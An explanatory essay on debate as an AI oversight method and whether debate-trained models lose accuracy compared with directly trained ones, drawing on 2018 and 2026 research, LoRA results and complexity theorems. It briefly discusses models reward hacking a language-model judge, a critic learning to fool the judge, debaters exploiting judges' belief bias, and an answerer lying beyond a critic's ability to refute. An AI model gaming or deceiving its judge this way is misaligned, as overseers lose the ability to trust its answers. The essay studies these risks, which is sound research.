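# Do agents trained for debate lose capability compared with agents trained to answer directly?

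## The debate game and what a loss of performance would mean

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training makes the model more likely to argue as the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They argued that people can often recognise good work they could not produce, but once the work is difficult enough, it can contain flaws too subtle for them to find. A second system, as capable as the first and rewarded for finding flaws, could point these out.

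The 2018 paper also has a short section on how debate training might reduce performance. A model that has to learn to debate has more to learn than one that only has to answer, and it may end up worse at answering. Experiments that train capable language models both ways appeared only in 2026. How much they can show depends on what "worse" means, since a model can fall behind after debate training for several reasons, some of them unrelated to the difficulty of debating.

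### The rules of the game

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

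The judge also needs instructions, and the paper's example is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither player lists every consideration, and a player who drops a line of argument, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, loses. The judge therefore has to follow only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. The best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but an amateur can count the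 score after one game between strong players and learn something about which of them is better.

Debate agents are trained by reinforcement learning. A model produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy. In debate, the judge's verdict supplies the reward, and one set of weights can play both sides. The advantage of this setup, called self-play, is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the player. By 2018, self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go and Dota 2. People judge slowly, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the games.

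The game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) differs slightly from the 2018 version. Only one player, the answerer, proposes a solution, and the other, the critic, argues that it is wrong. A weaker language model then votes eight times on who won, and each player's reward is its share of the votes. If the answerer gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The 2018 rules let both players defend the same answer, but here the critic's reward always rises when the judge rejects the solution.

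For the question of lost performance, the most important feature of the original rules is that nobody has to run the debate when using the trained model. Irving and colleagues remark that at test time it is enough to stop after step 2. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the same plan of keeping only the answerer's first response in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares the paper's title. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, suspect that many readers have missed this because "getting AIs to debate" sounds like something one does when a question arrives.

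Any loss that matters must therefore show in that first answer. Users never see the critic's arguments, so a critic's bluffing or nitpicking matters only if it affects what the answerer learned. A model that became a superb critic but a slightly worse answerer would still have lost performance.

### The hope and the worry

Irving and colleagues did not expect a large loss. Their central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, they write, one can hope that debate agents end up "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI", by which they mean agents trained with no safety measures. This hope concerns play at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In support, they note that debate does not restrict the network's structure. The networks that learned Go through self-play were ordinary image-processing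 networks, with nothing about the tree of Go moves built in.

That is a reason why debate need not weaken a model, but it is not evidence that debate doesn't. The paper's one machine-learning experiment could not provide that evidence either. Two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which had to guess the digit from those pixels alone. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% under debate. But a search procedure chose the pixels, running 10,000 simulated continuations per move. No network learned to debate, so the experiment did not test the limits of a network's capacity.

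Section 5.4 of the paper, "Will agents trained for debate lose performance?", raises the concern that playing the debate game may require more model capacity than knowing the answer does, even if people can follow and correctly judge debates between strong agents. Capacity is how much a network of a given size can learn to do, as distinct from how long it trains or how long it computes before replying. If debate does require more capacity, aligned systems that use it will be weaker than systems trained in other ways, and developers will be less likely to use it. The section does not estimate the size of the loss.

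The paper then gives three reasons for hope. Direct training often needs an auxiliary network too, such as the value network that predicts expected reward during training and is not used afterwards. Looking for reasons and counterarguments is a good way to think, so a sufficiently strong model might argue against itself internally even if nobody trained it to. And a stronger model whose answers nobody can explain may be too untrustworthy to use, in which case waiting for debate to produce strong agents would lose little, provided the delay is acceptable. Unlike the first two, this last reason applies even if debate-trained agents are weaker, since the weakness may be worth accepting.

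Section 5.4 closes by discussing debate's need for human judges. A rival developer might train complex behaviour in a simulated environment that has little to do with human goals but produces experience far faster than people can answer questions, even if the result is unsafe. Models that predict human judgements would narrow the gap, though competing with pure simulation may remain hard, according to the section. This disadvantage comes from the speed and price of training data, so it would remain even if debating took no extra capacity.

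OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, raises the concern that debate-trained agents use more computation than agents that learn to answer directly, so less safe methods that use less computation might outperform them. This is different from the concern about model capacity in section 5.4. A model can use more computation in training and still end up just as accurate, but further training can't remove a capacity limit.

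### Alignment taxes and competitiveness

A modest loss of accuracy matters even if debate makes models safer, because developers choose between methods, and a safer method only helps if they adopt it. Researchers discuss this problem under the name "alignment tax". *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the tax as the extra money, developer time, computation and performance that developers must spend or give up to make a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, for the possibility that aligned models are weaker than raw ones.

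*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Two months earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had separated performance, cost and date competitiveness. The capacity worry is about performance competitiveness, and the remark about human input is about training competitiveness.

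Hubinger has mixed views on training models through debate. Self-play has a good record in games, but a human judge reduces the amount of training data, so the model has to learn more from each game. He is more hopeful about performance because of a theorem. If the players can also cross-examine earlier versions of each other, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. He adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the capacity worry, which is about which of two models of the same finite size gives better answers.

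### Where the reward comes from

"Training in other ways" is too vague, because training a model only to give answers still requires a reward, and that reward can come from very different sources.

The cleanest source is an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. For a prompt x and a response y the reward is

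$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where α is a fixed positive number. A program does the checking, so the signal contains little noise. But as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out in its review of such methods, answer-key reward works only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and on hard problems correct answers may be so rare that the model seldom receives any reward to learn from. Competition mathematics has answer keys. Open-ended research and good writing do not.

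When there is no answer key, a judge can read the answer and score it without a critic, which is called judge-only reward. When the judge is an AI model, this is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Wells and colleagues call their version "consultancy". The weakness of judge-only reward is that the model learns to please the judge, which is not the same as being right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task.

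Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the examples of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its job and a language model that writes long explanations because the model scoring it associates length with quality. The book advises logging real task performance separately from reward, since reward can rise while performance falls. This is why researchers test debate on mathematics, even though the subject hardly needs it. They can hide the answer key from training and still use it to measure whether the answers are improving.

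Debate is an attempt to improve on judge-only reward. The judge still decides, but now an opponent has every incentive to expose a wrong answer that merely looks right. (The critic may learn to fool the judge as well, which is a serious problem for the experiments.)

A debate-trained model can be compared with a model trained on an answer key or with one trained on judge-only reward. The model trained on an answer key shows roughly what the same network could achieve with near-perfect feedback. Kenton and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit, and Wells and colleagues expected the same of it, with consultancy as the lower limit. But the tasks for which people want debate have no answer key to train on, so the alternative there is judge-only reward. On those tasks, a debate-trained model could fall well short of the upper limit and still be the best model anyone knows how to train.

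### Four costs under one name

The capacity worry is that an agent trained for debate would be less accurate than a direct answerer of the same size. If we train two identical networks until neither improves further, one only to answer and the other to both answer and criticize, the second might level off at a lower accuracy because criticism uses some of its capacity. The next section covers whether there is good reason to expect this.

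Debate may also simply need more training. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training took more steps than judge-only training to reach its best accuracy. They expected this because only half of each batch trained the answerer's solutions, and because they had cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. A model that learns more slowly for these reasons can catch up with extra steps, so comparing both models after the same number of steps would make slower learning look like a loss of ability.

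Debate could also require more computation at test time. It need not if the model stops after its answer, as the 2018 rules allow. But Irving and colleagues mention that agents could simulate debates at test time to strengthen their answers, which would add computation to every question. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike shows how to express lost accuracy as extra computation. If an aligned model needs T% more computation per question to match the accuracy of its unaligned rival, the tax is T%. Sampling two answers every time and keeping the better one, for example, is a 100% tax. This conversion is useful for commercial comparisons, but it assumes that something can tell which answer is better, and that is hard to do on the tasks that motivate debate.

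Finally, the judge may impose a ceiling. Irving and colleagues illustrate the point with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can perform only a limited amount of checking and who says yes (1) or no (0). A model that must convince this judge with no opponent present can establish, for a question q, claims of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1,$$

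meaning that there is some statement x the judge will accept. Add one reply from a critic and the form becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

meaning that there is some x the judge will accept whatever objection y the critic raises. Each further round adds another alternation and, as far as anyone knows, extends the class of questions that the same limited judge can settle. With enough rounds and perfect play, the authors argue, the only remaining limits are the capacity of the models and our ability to train them.

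Human judges are not algorithms, however, and the authors say that the argument is an analogy. They think that above some threshold of judging ability, model capacity becomes the practical limit, and they leave open whether people are above it. Below the threshold, a larger model will not help much because the problem is what gets rewarded, but a better judge or better rules might help.

### Telling the costs apart

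A single comparison between a debate-trained model and another model combines most of these losses. Separating them requires four training arrangements that start from the same network. The accuracies below are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| | Arrangement | Roles the network learns | What sets the reward | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer key, answering only | Answerer | Answer key | 80% |
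| 2 | Answer key, plus critic role | Answerer and critic, same weights | Answer key for both roles | 79% |
| 3 | Debate | Answerer and critic, same weights | Judge who reads answer and critique | 76% |
| 4 | Judge-only | Answerer | Judge who reads only the answer | 73% |

As in the second row, an answer key can also be used to train a critic, by rewarding it for correctly saying whether a given answer is right or wrong. The critic doesn't have to persuade a judge, so the judge's weaknesses don't affect its training.

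In this example, debate ends up 4 points below answer-key training. Adding the critic role while keeping the answer key lowers accuracy from 80 to 79, so 1 point comes from sharing the network between two jobs. Replacing the answer key with a judge while keeping both jobs lowers it from 79 to 76, so the other 3 points come from the weaker reward. Only the drop from 80 to 79 tests the capacity worry. Someone who had measured only the 80 and the 76 could not tell how much of the loss, if any, came from capacity. If practice at criticism made the model better at answering, accuracy in the second row might even be 81, and the weaker reward would then account for a loss of 5 points.

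In the last row, debate beats judge-only training by 3 points, despite losing 1 point to sharing. If the effects add, which they may not, the critic's help to the judge raised debate's score by about 4 points. The same invented data therefore support "debate loses 4 points" and "debate gains 3 points". Both statements are true, and which one is relevant depends on whether an answer key was ever available.

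The two 2026 teams compared models trained under the first, third and fourth arrangements, but not the second. Kenton and colleagues compared answer-key training, debate and judge-only training, while Wells and colleagues compared answer-key training, consultancy and two forms of debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that with shared weights the answerer and the critic may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate weights would double the memory required. They also trained a critic on correct labels, but they held the answerer's solutions fixed, so the experiment can show whether the model is able to learn criticism but not whether learning it made the answers worse.

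A proper version of the missing comparison would give both networks the same number of attempts at answering, in addition to the second network's practice as critic, because otherwise the second network would have practised answering less. Both would have to train until their performance levelled off. The test might still miss some loss of capacity, since in a real debate the answerer has to write for a judge as well as be right. Kenton and colleagues found that requiring the answerer to set out its solutions in numbered steps, with no critic present, lowered its best accuracy, and they speculate that the formatting diverted capacity from the mathematics. In a full debate, any such effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the judge.

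Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would also help. If limited capacity causes the gap between the first two arrangements, the gap should shrink as the network grows and has room for both roles. A gap that didn't shrink would suggest that the roles interfere for some other reason or that the training was poorly tuned.

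## Whether debating well takes more model capacity than knowing the answer

Irving and colleagues state the capacity worry in two sentences and leave most of the reasoning to the reader. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. A network of a given size can learn only so much, and this limit matters in practice.
2. Winning debates takes knowledge or skill that knowing the answer does not.
3. The extra skills compete with answering for the same parameters.
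4. The competition makes the opening answer worse.
5. Developers therefore prefer models trained to answer directly.

The argument needs all five, and some are much weaker than others.

### Is capacity scarce?

Base models keep improving as developers add parameters, so capacity is clearly scarce in pretraining, where a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. But the 2026 debate experiments trained models that were already pretrained, and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining seems to need very little capacity.

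The best evidence is in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company. It tests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a large model while changing few numbers. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W of the original network and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

Here γ is a constant, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Across all of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, rank-1 training adjusts about 3 million.

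Thinking Machines Lab trained this model on two sets of math problems with an answer-key reward, first updating every parameter and then using LoRA at various ranks. Even rank 1 appeared to reach the same peak accuracy as full training, though the results were noisy. In a larger run with a different model and harder problems, LoRA adapters of different sizes also performed about as well as full training.

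The authors expected this, because reinforcement learning supplies so little information. In the methods they used, the update from one attempt is

$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where τ is the text the model produced and Adv, the advantage, is how much better than expected the attempt scored. S depends only on the model and its own text. Whatever the update reveals about the reward function R must therefore come through the single number Adv, which gives

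$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}) \lesssim \log_2 B$$

bits if the advantage can take B different values. When answers are simply right or wrong, that is about one bit per attempt, however long the text. Training on roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each can deliver about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter has nearly ten times that many parameters.

Similar arithmetic suggests that learning to debate would not use up a network's capacity either. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the reward depends on eight judge votes, so it can take nine values and carry at most 3.2 bits per attempt, ignoring penalties for length and format. With 320,000 attempts in each role, a run would supply at most about 2 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab cites a finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits. This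 is an extrapolation, because the LoRA experiments used a fixed answer key, while a debater's opponent changes throughout training.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues made the updates far smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), using a version of LoRA in which many layers share the same few trainable numbers. Training just 13 of these numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 to imitate worked solutions instead raised it only to 83%. They also trained the model on harder problems. Training 196 parameters raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 53.2%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

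Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a mathematics course. Morris and colleagues suggest that the network already contained the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Their results give this some support. In a second table, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, so much of the 15-point gain may depend on how the testers prompted or scored it. Tiny updates also worked much less well on some models. For Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics, training 196 parameters recovered only 6.5 of the 22.3 points that full training gained. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

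These results therefore don't show how much a network must store before debate training begins. An adapter of 3 million parameters is enough because the 8 billion frozen parameters provide most of the capability. If the frozen network already contains the relevant mathematics and a great deal of human argument, reinforcement learning only has to draw on them. Reinforcement learning would be very slow to add a missing fact that the debate depends on, because each attempt provides only one bit of information.

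A shortage of capacity may also be hard to recognise. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an adapter on more supervised data than it could hold, the adapter learned more slowly rather than levelling off at a fixed error. A capacity limit in debate training could therefore look like slow training, and waiting for two models to level off before comparing them might take very long runs.

### Knowing an answer and defending it

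An example in the 2018 paper shows precisely how knowing an answer differs from defending it. The question is how many primes there are below a large number. For 2^20, or 1,048,576, the correct count is 82,025. The judge can add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime, but cannot count the primes in a huge range.

The answerer states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, below 524,288 (43,390). That leaves 38,635 for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the critic points out which. The answerer then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks it.

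Suppose the answerer claims one prime too many and always places the extra one in the lower half:

| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | True count | Answerer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,025 | 82,026 |
| 1 | 0 to 524,287 | 43,390 | 43,391 |
| 2 | 0 to 262,143 | 23,000 | 23,001 |
| 10 | 0 to 1,023 | 172 | 173 |
| 18 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 19 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

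The answerer ends up maintaining that 0 is a prime number, and loses.

Suppose an honest answerer has memorised only the correct total, 82,025. Asked how many primes lie below 524,288, it guesses 43,000. This makes its counts for both halves of the range wrong, so the critic can attack either one, and the answerer loses the debate even though its total is correct.

A model can memorise the total in 17 bits. Memorising enough to defend it takes much more, because the critic chooses the path and the answerer might have to supply a count at any of 1,048,575 midpoints. A list marking every number as prime or not would be enough, at about a million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is half a million parameters, compared with nine for the total alone. Reinforcement learning would struggle to teach such a list, since the whole run of 320,000 attempts described above could deliver less than a third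 of it. The gap widens for larger ranges. The number of primes below 2^100 fits into 100 bits, but the list would need 2^100 bits, more than all the world's computers could hold.

However, only a model that looks up its answers needs this extra capacity. A model that has learned a procedure for counting primes can apply it at any midpoint, and the procedure is no longer for a range of a million than for a range of a thousand. To defend its answer, such a model has to run the procedure up to 20 more times, which takes more computation but not more capacity. The computation can be substantial, since the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for n-bit numbers. Their analysis avoids this problem by giving the players unlimited computing power, and later theorems address how much an honest debater needs.

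Memorised answers are also a poor model of how people want to use debate. The intended questions are ones that nobody has answered yet, so no network can have memorised the answers.

The prime game is easy for a model that has a procedure because each challenge is another question of the same kind as the first. Go has this property too, since defending a move means choosing more good moves, which a Go program already learns to do. For questions in ordinary language, what a model needs for debating overlaps less neatly with what it needs for answering, but still overlaps a lot. In the vacation debate, any sensible adviser would have needed the passport fact that defeats the argument for Bali before recommending a destination.

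Some debating skills have no such overlap with answering. A debater has to give its reasons briefly, in steps that a weaker judge can check. Irving and colleagues think the best players would probably also learn to influence the judge's belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Persuasion does seem to be a separate skill. In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to convince a judge of the right verdict more slowly than it learned to reach that verdict itself.

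A model might also answer well by recognising patterns that it cannot break down into steps, as an experienced doctor may correctly suspect a disease before being able to say why. If much of a large model's ability is like this, debating takes more than knowing the answer. We can't learn from the prime example how much of a model's ability is like this, because everything in that example breaks down into steps.

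### One network with two jobs

Extra skills reduce accuracy only if they interfere with answering. They might instead help, since two tasks can use the same internal features. Reinforcement learning researchers have long faced a version of this problem, because many systems need both a policy, which chooses actions, and a value estimate, which predicts the expected reward. Designers can put both in one network or use a separate network for each.

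AlphaGo Zero used a single network both to propose moves and to estimate who was winning. It learned Go entirely from games against itself, starting with random moves. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had defeated a human champion and used a separate network for each task. DeepMind also compared the two designs directly and found that the single network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves, but the program that used it was stronger by around 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate players. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% against the weaker player.

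AlphaGo Zero's gain from merging two jobs in one network does not show that a second job does no harm. AlphaGo Zero uses both outputs while it plays, because it searches through possible continuations and the value estimates guide the search. One network also takes less computation to run than two, which the developers thought explained part of the gain. A debate-trained model that stops after its first answer makes no use of its critic. The closest equivalent in Go is the network's prediction of the next move before any search, and merging the two jobs made that prediction slightly less accurate.

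The two jobs can also disrupt each other. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, trained agents to play the 16 video games of a benchmark called Procgen. The standard method they started from trains the policy and the value estimate in one network at the same time. Their alternative alternates between two phases. In the first, the policy and the value estimate learn in separate networks. In the second, the policy network also learns to predict value, by minimising

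$$L = \tfrac12\,(V-\hat V)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{old}},\pi],$$

where V is its prediction and V̂ the target. The last term penalises any change from the old policy π_old to the new policy π, so the network picks up useful features from the value task while its choice of actions stays nearly the same.

Agents trained in this way learned faster in nearly every game than agents trained by a carefully tuned version of the standard method. But when Cobbe and colleagues separated the two jobs completely by giving the standard method a network for each, it did worse, because in these games the policy depends heavily on features learned from the value task.

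Their most useful result for the capacity worry concerns size. Two networks have about twice as many parameters as one, so the improvement might have come from the extra room. To save memory, the team also built a version with a single network. During the first phase, it stopped the value task from changing the layers that both jobs share, and in the second phase it let the value task change everything. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks. Most of the interference therefore came from how and when the two tasks changed the shared weights, and hardly any from a shortage of weights. (The experiments measured how fast agents learned over 100 million steps of play. They do not establish where performance would eventually level off.)

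*DNA* (2022) reproduces one cause of interference in a toy problem. It compares one joint network trained on two tasks with two separate networks trained on one task each. The noise in the second task was fixed at 1, while the noise in the first varied from 0.1 to 100. When the first task had little noise, the tasks did not interfere. As its noise increased, the joint network eventually got worse at the second task, but the separate networks did not. The joint network had hidden layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and each separate network had two hidden layers of 1,024. Both designs had about 2.1 million weights between their hidden layers, so a lack of capacity does not explain the joint network's worse result.

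A debate critic's reward comes from a fallible judge. If that reward is very noisy, training the critic may damage the answerer's skill even in a network with plenty of capacity. A larger network might then help less than a more consistent judge or more votes per debate. Kenton and colleagues averaged over eight votes in their experiment, which should reduce this noise but can't remove errors that the judge makes every time.

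For language models trained to debate, there is hardly any direct evidence of interference. Kenton and colleagues train the same weights as both answerer and critic, mixing attempts in both roles in each batch, but they did not measure whether this causes interference. Irving and colleagues had imagined that interference could take the form of a cycle in which both players learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching answerers from different points in training against slightly earlier and later critics, and saw no clear sign of any.

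Developers worried about interference between the roles can also give each role its own weights, and LoRA might avoid the doubled memory that Kenton and colleagues mention. The roles could share one frozen network and have separate adapters, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server can keep many adapters in memory at once. Two rank-1 adapters would add about 6 million parameters to a model of 8 billion, less than 0.1%. In a game where the answerer speaks only once, its adapter would learn only to answer, exactly as in direct training.

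Giving each role its own adapter also has drawbacks. Shared weights keep the players evenly matched, and Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger answerer could tell lies that the critic can't refute. The critic also has to keep learning. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than judge-only training. With separate adapters, what one role learns no longer helps the other, which was a serious loss in the Procgen games. Still, the roles compete for parameters only when they share them, and developers who find this harmful can use separate adapters.

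### What happens to the opening answer

Even if the two roles compete, criticism might suffer rather than answering. Nobody needs the critic after training, so developers could give answering more weight or train the critic less often. Cobbe and colleagues similarly found that running their second phase too often hurt performance, and they settled on once every 32 policy updates. In debate, though, a critic that is weak from too little training gives the judge less help, and the answerer then learns from worse rewards.

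Debate training could also make the opening answer worse for a reason that has little to do with limited capacity. The honest answerer that had only the figure 82,025 lost its debate. If this keeps happening, training won't reward the model for stating the figure. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a player that admits ignorance and can justify it, so the model might learn to say that it cannot determine the number of primes, while a directly trained model of the same size would give the correct number. The debate-trained model's first answer would then be less accurate because the model could not defend the figure, even though it had learned it.

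How much is lost this way depends on the rules. In the main game that Kenton and colleagues used, the critic replies once and the answerer never has to respond. They instruct the judge to decide by whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a right answer with a thin explanation can still win. With 20 rounds of questioning, such an answer would be much more likely to lose, but the judge would also catch more wrong answers.

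Kenton and colleagues found lower accuracy when they required solutions in numbered steps, the only reported result that looks like a capacity loss in the answer itself. Their explanation, that formatting diverted capacity from mathematics, is speculative, and the LoRA results make it look doubtful. If a rank-1 adapter is enough to learn competition mathematics from rewards, learning to number steps should still leave enough capacity for the mathematics. The team also limited the number of characters in each step and penalised violations. These rules may instead have trained the model to format tidily at the expense of correct answers.

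### What developers would choose

On tasks without an answer key, the alternative to debate is training with a judge alone. A small loss from sharing the network then matters only if it exceeds the benefit of having a critic help the judge.

Developers could also offset a capacity loss by paying for a larger model, and this expense may fall over time. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full training's performance. They tested this only on math problems with an answer key, but if it holds for debate, learning a second role should take up a smaller share of a larger network.

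For a developer deciding today whether to use debate, the other drawbacks that Kenton and colleagues list are probably more important. Debate takes more training steps, makes the software more complex and makes reinforcement learning harder to get right. These problems would remain even if learning to critique took no model capacity away from answering.

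## How much computation an honest debater needs

A model that counts primes by a procedure can defend its total without extra capacity, but it has to rerun the procedure at every challenge. Complexity theorists have tried to determine how much extra computation a truthful debater needs in general. The amount can be modest, but their guarantees cover only models that can lay out an argument people could check step by step.

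### Players with unlimited computing power

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about debate on problems in a class called PSPACE. A problem is in PSPACE if some algorithm can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question of n bits. There is no limit on how long the algorithm runs. Examples include finding perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps, provided that the description of the system at any one moment stays small. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge (one that takes at most a fixed power of n steps) for whom optimal play by the debaters, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

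The proof is short because a textbook result does most of the work. Any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE can be rewritten as a longer version of the alternating formulas that describe a debate,

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1,$$

where H is again the judge's check and the number of alternations is polynomial. If the true answer is yes, the answerer therefore has a winning choice at every turn, and if it is no, the critic can always win.

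In a debate with 100 one-bit moves, the judge reads only 100 bits, but a player may have to consider 2^100 (about 10^30) lines of play to choose the right opening move. Irving and colleagues allow this by giving the players "arbitrary computational power" and limiting only the judge. Their theorem therefore shows which questions a judge could supervise, but not whether arguing for an answer takes more computation than finding it.

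Debating honestly sometimes takes little more computation than answering directly. The players can debate a simulation of n steps by halving, as in the prime-counting game, with the answerer stating the result at the midpoint of each disputed stretch. An answerer that ran the simulation to get its answer, but kept no notes, can recompute the midpoints in n/2 + n/4 + n/8 + … steps, which is less than n, so debating at most doubles its work. But an answerer that predicted the final state in some quicker way would have to run the simulation for the first time.

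### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit how much computation the honest player needs. They start from a procedure that reaches a yes-or-no answer in T steps and can be written in ordinary language. Some steps require a human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. Debate is doubly efficient if the honest player needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest player must also win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

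Their central theorem applies when people always give the same answer to the same question. If l is the length of a question put to a person, there is a debate protocol in which

$$\text{honest player: } O(T\log T), \qquad \text{judge: } O(l\log T), \qquad \text{human judgements: } O(1).$$

The notation O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The protocol has three steps:

1. The answerer writes out the transcript, a record of every step of the procedure, ending in its answer.
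2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step, asking a person if the step calls for a human judgement. If the step is right, the answerer wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

A transcript that ends in a wrong answer must contain a wrong step, which an honest critic can find by running the procedure and comparing the results with the transcript. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest critic, because a correct transcript has no wrong step. For a procedure of T steps, each honest player needs T log T basic operations, or roughly 20 million for a million steps, up to a constant factor. The judge checks only one step, however long the procedure is.

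People are less consistent than this, so a second theorem treats each human judgement as a random draw. The paper illustrates the theorem with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The answerer leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in the study. If the critic objects, the judge asks human raters, and the answerer wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

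The honest player's time and the number of human judgements now depend on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to errors in these probabilities. If every probability is off by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The honest player's time becomes O(K²T log T), and the number of human judgements becomes O(K²). If K stays small, this is nearly as good as before. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T, and the honest player's time grows as T³ log T. Ignoring constants, a 1,000-step procedure would then take 10 billion operations instead of 10,000.

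The constants are also large. In the published protocol, the judge samples the disputed step 192d² ln 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million human judgements on a single question. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce this number greatly, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But the theorem describes how the required resources grow, and does not estimate how much a real debate would need.

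### Answers reached by a short cut

The word "efficient" in these results is relative to T, the length of a procedure that a person could check in full if they had the time. It is not relative to the fastest way of finding the answer. If a model can find the answer in t steps, debating multiplies its work by about

$$\frac{T\log T}{t}.$$

A model that reached its answer by following the checkable procedure has t = T, so the factor is log T, or about 20 when T is a million steps. If the model instead took a shortcut of 1,000 steps, the factor is 20,000. For example, a model pretrained on hundreds of caffeine studies may be able to give the result at once, but to win the debate it has to search the literature, justify excluding each study it leaves out, and run the statistics.

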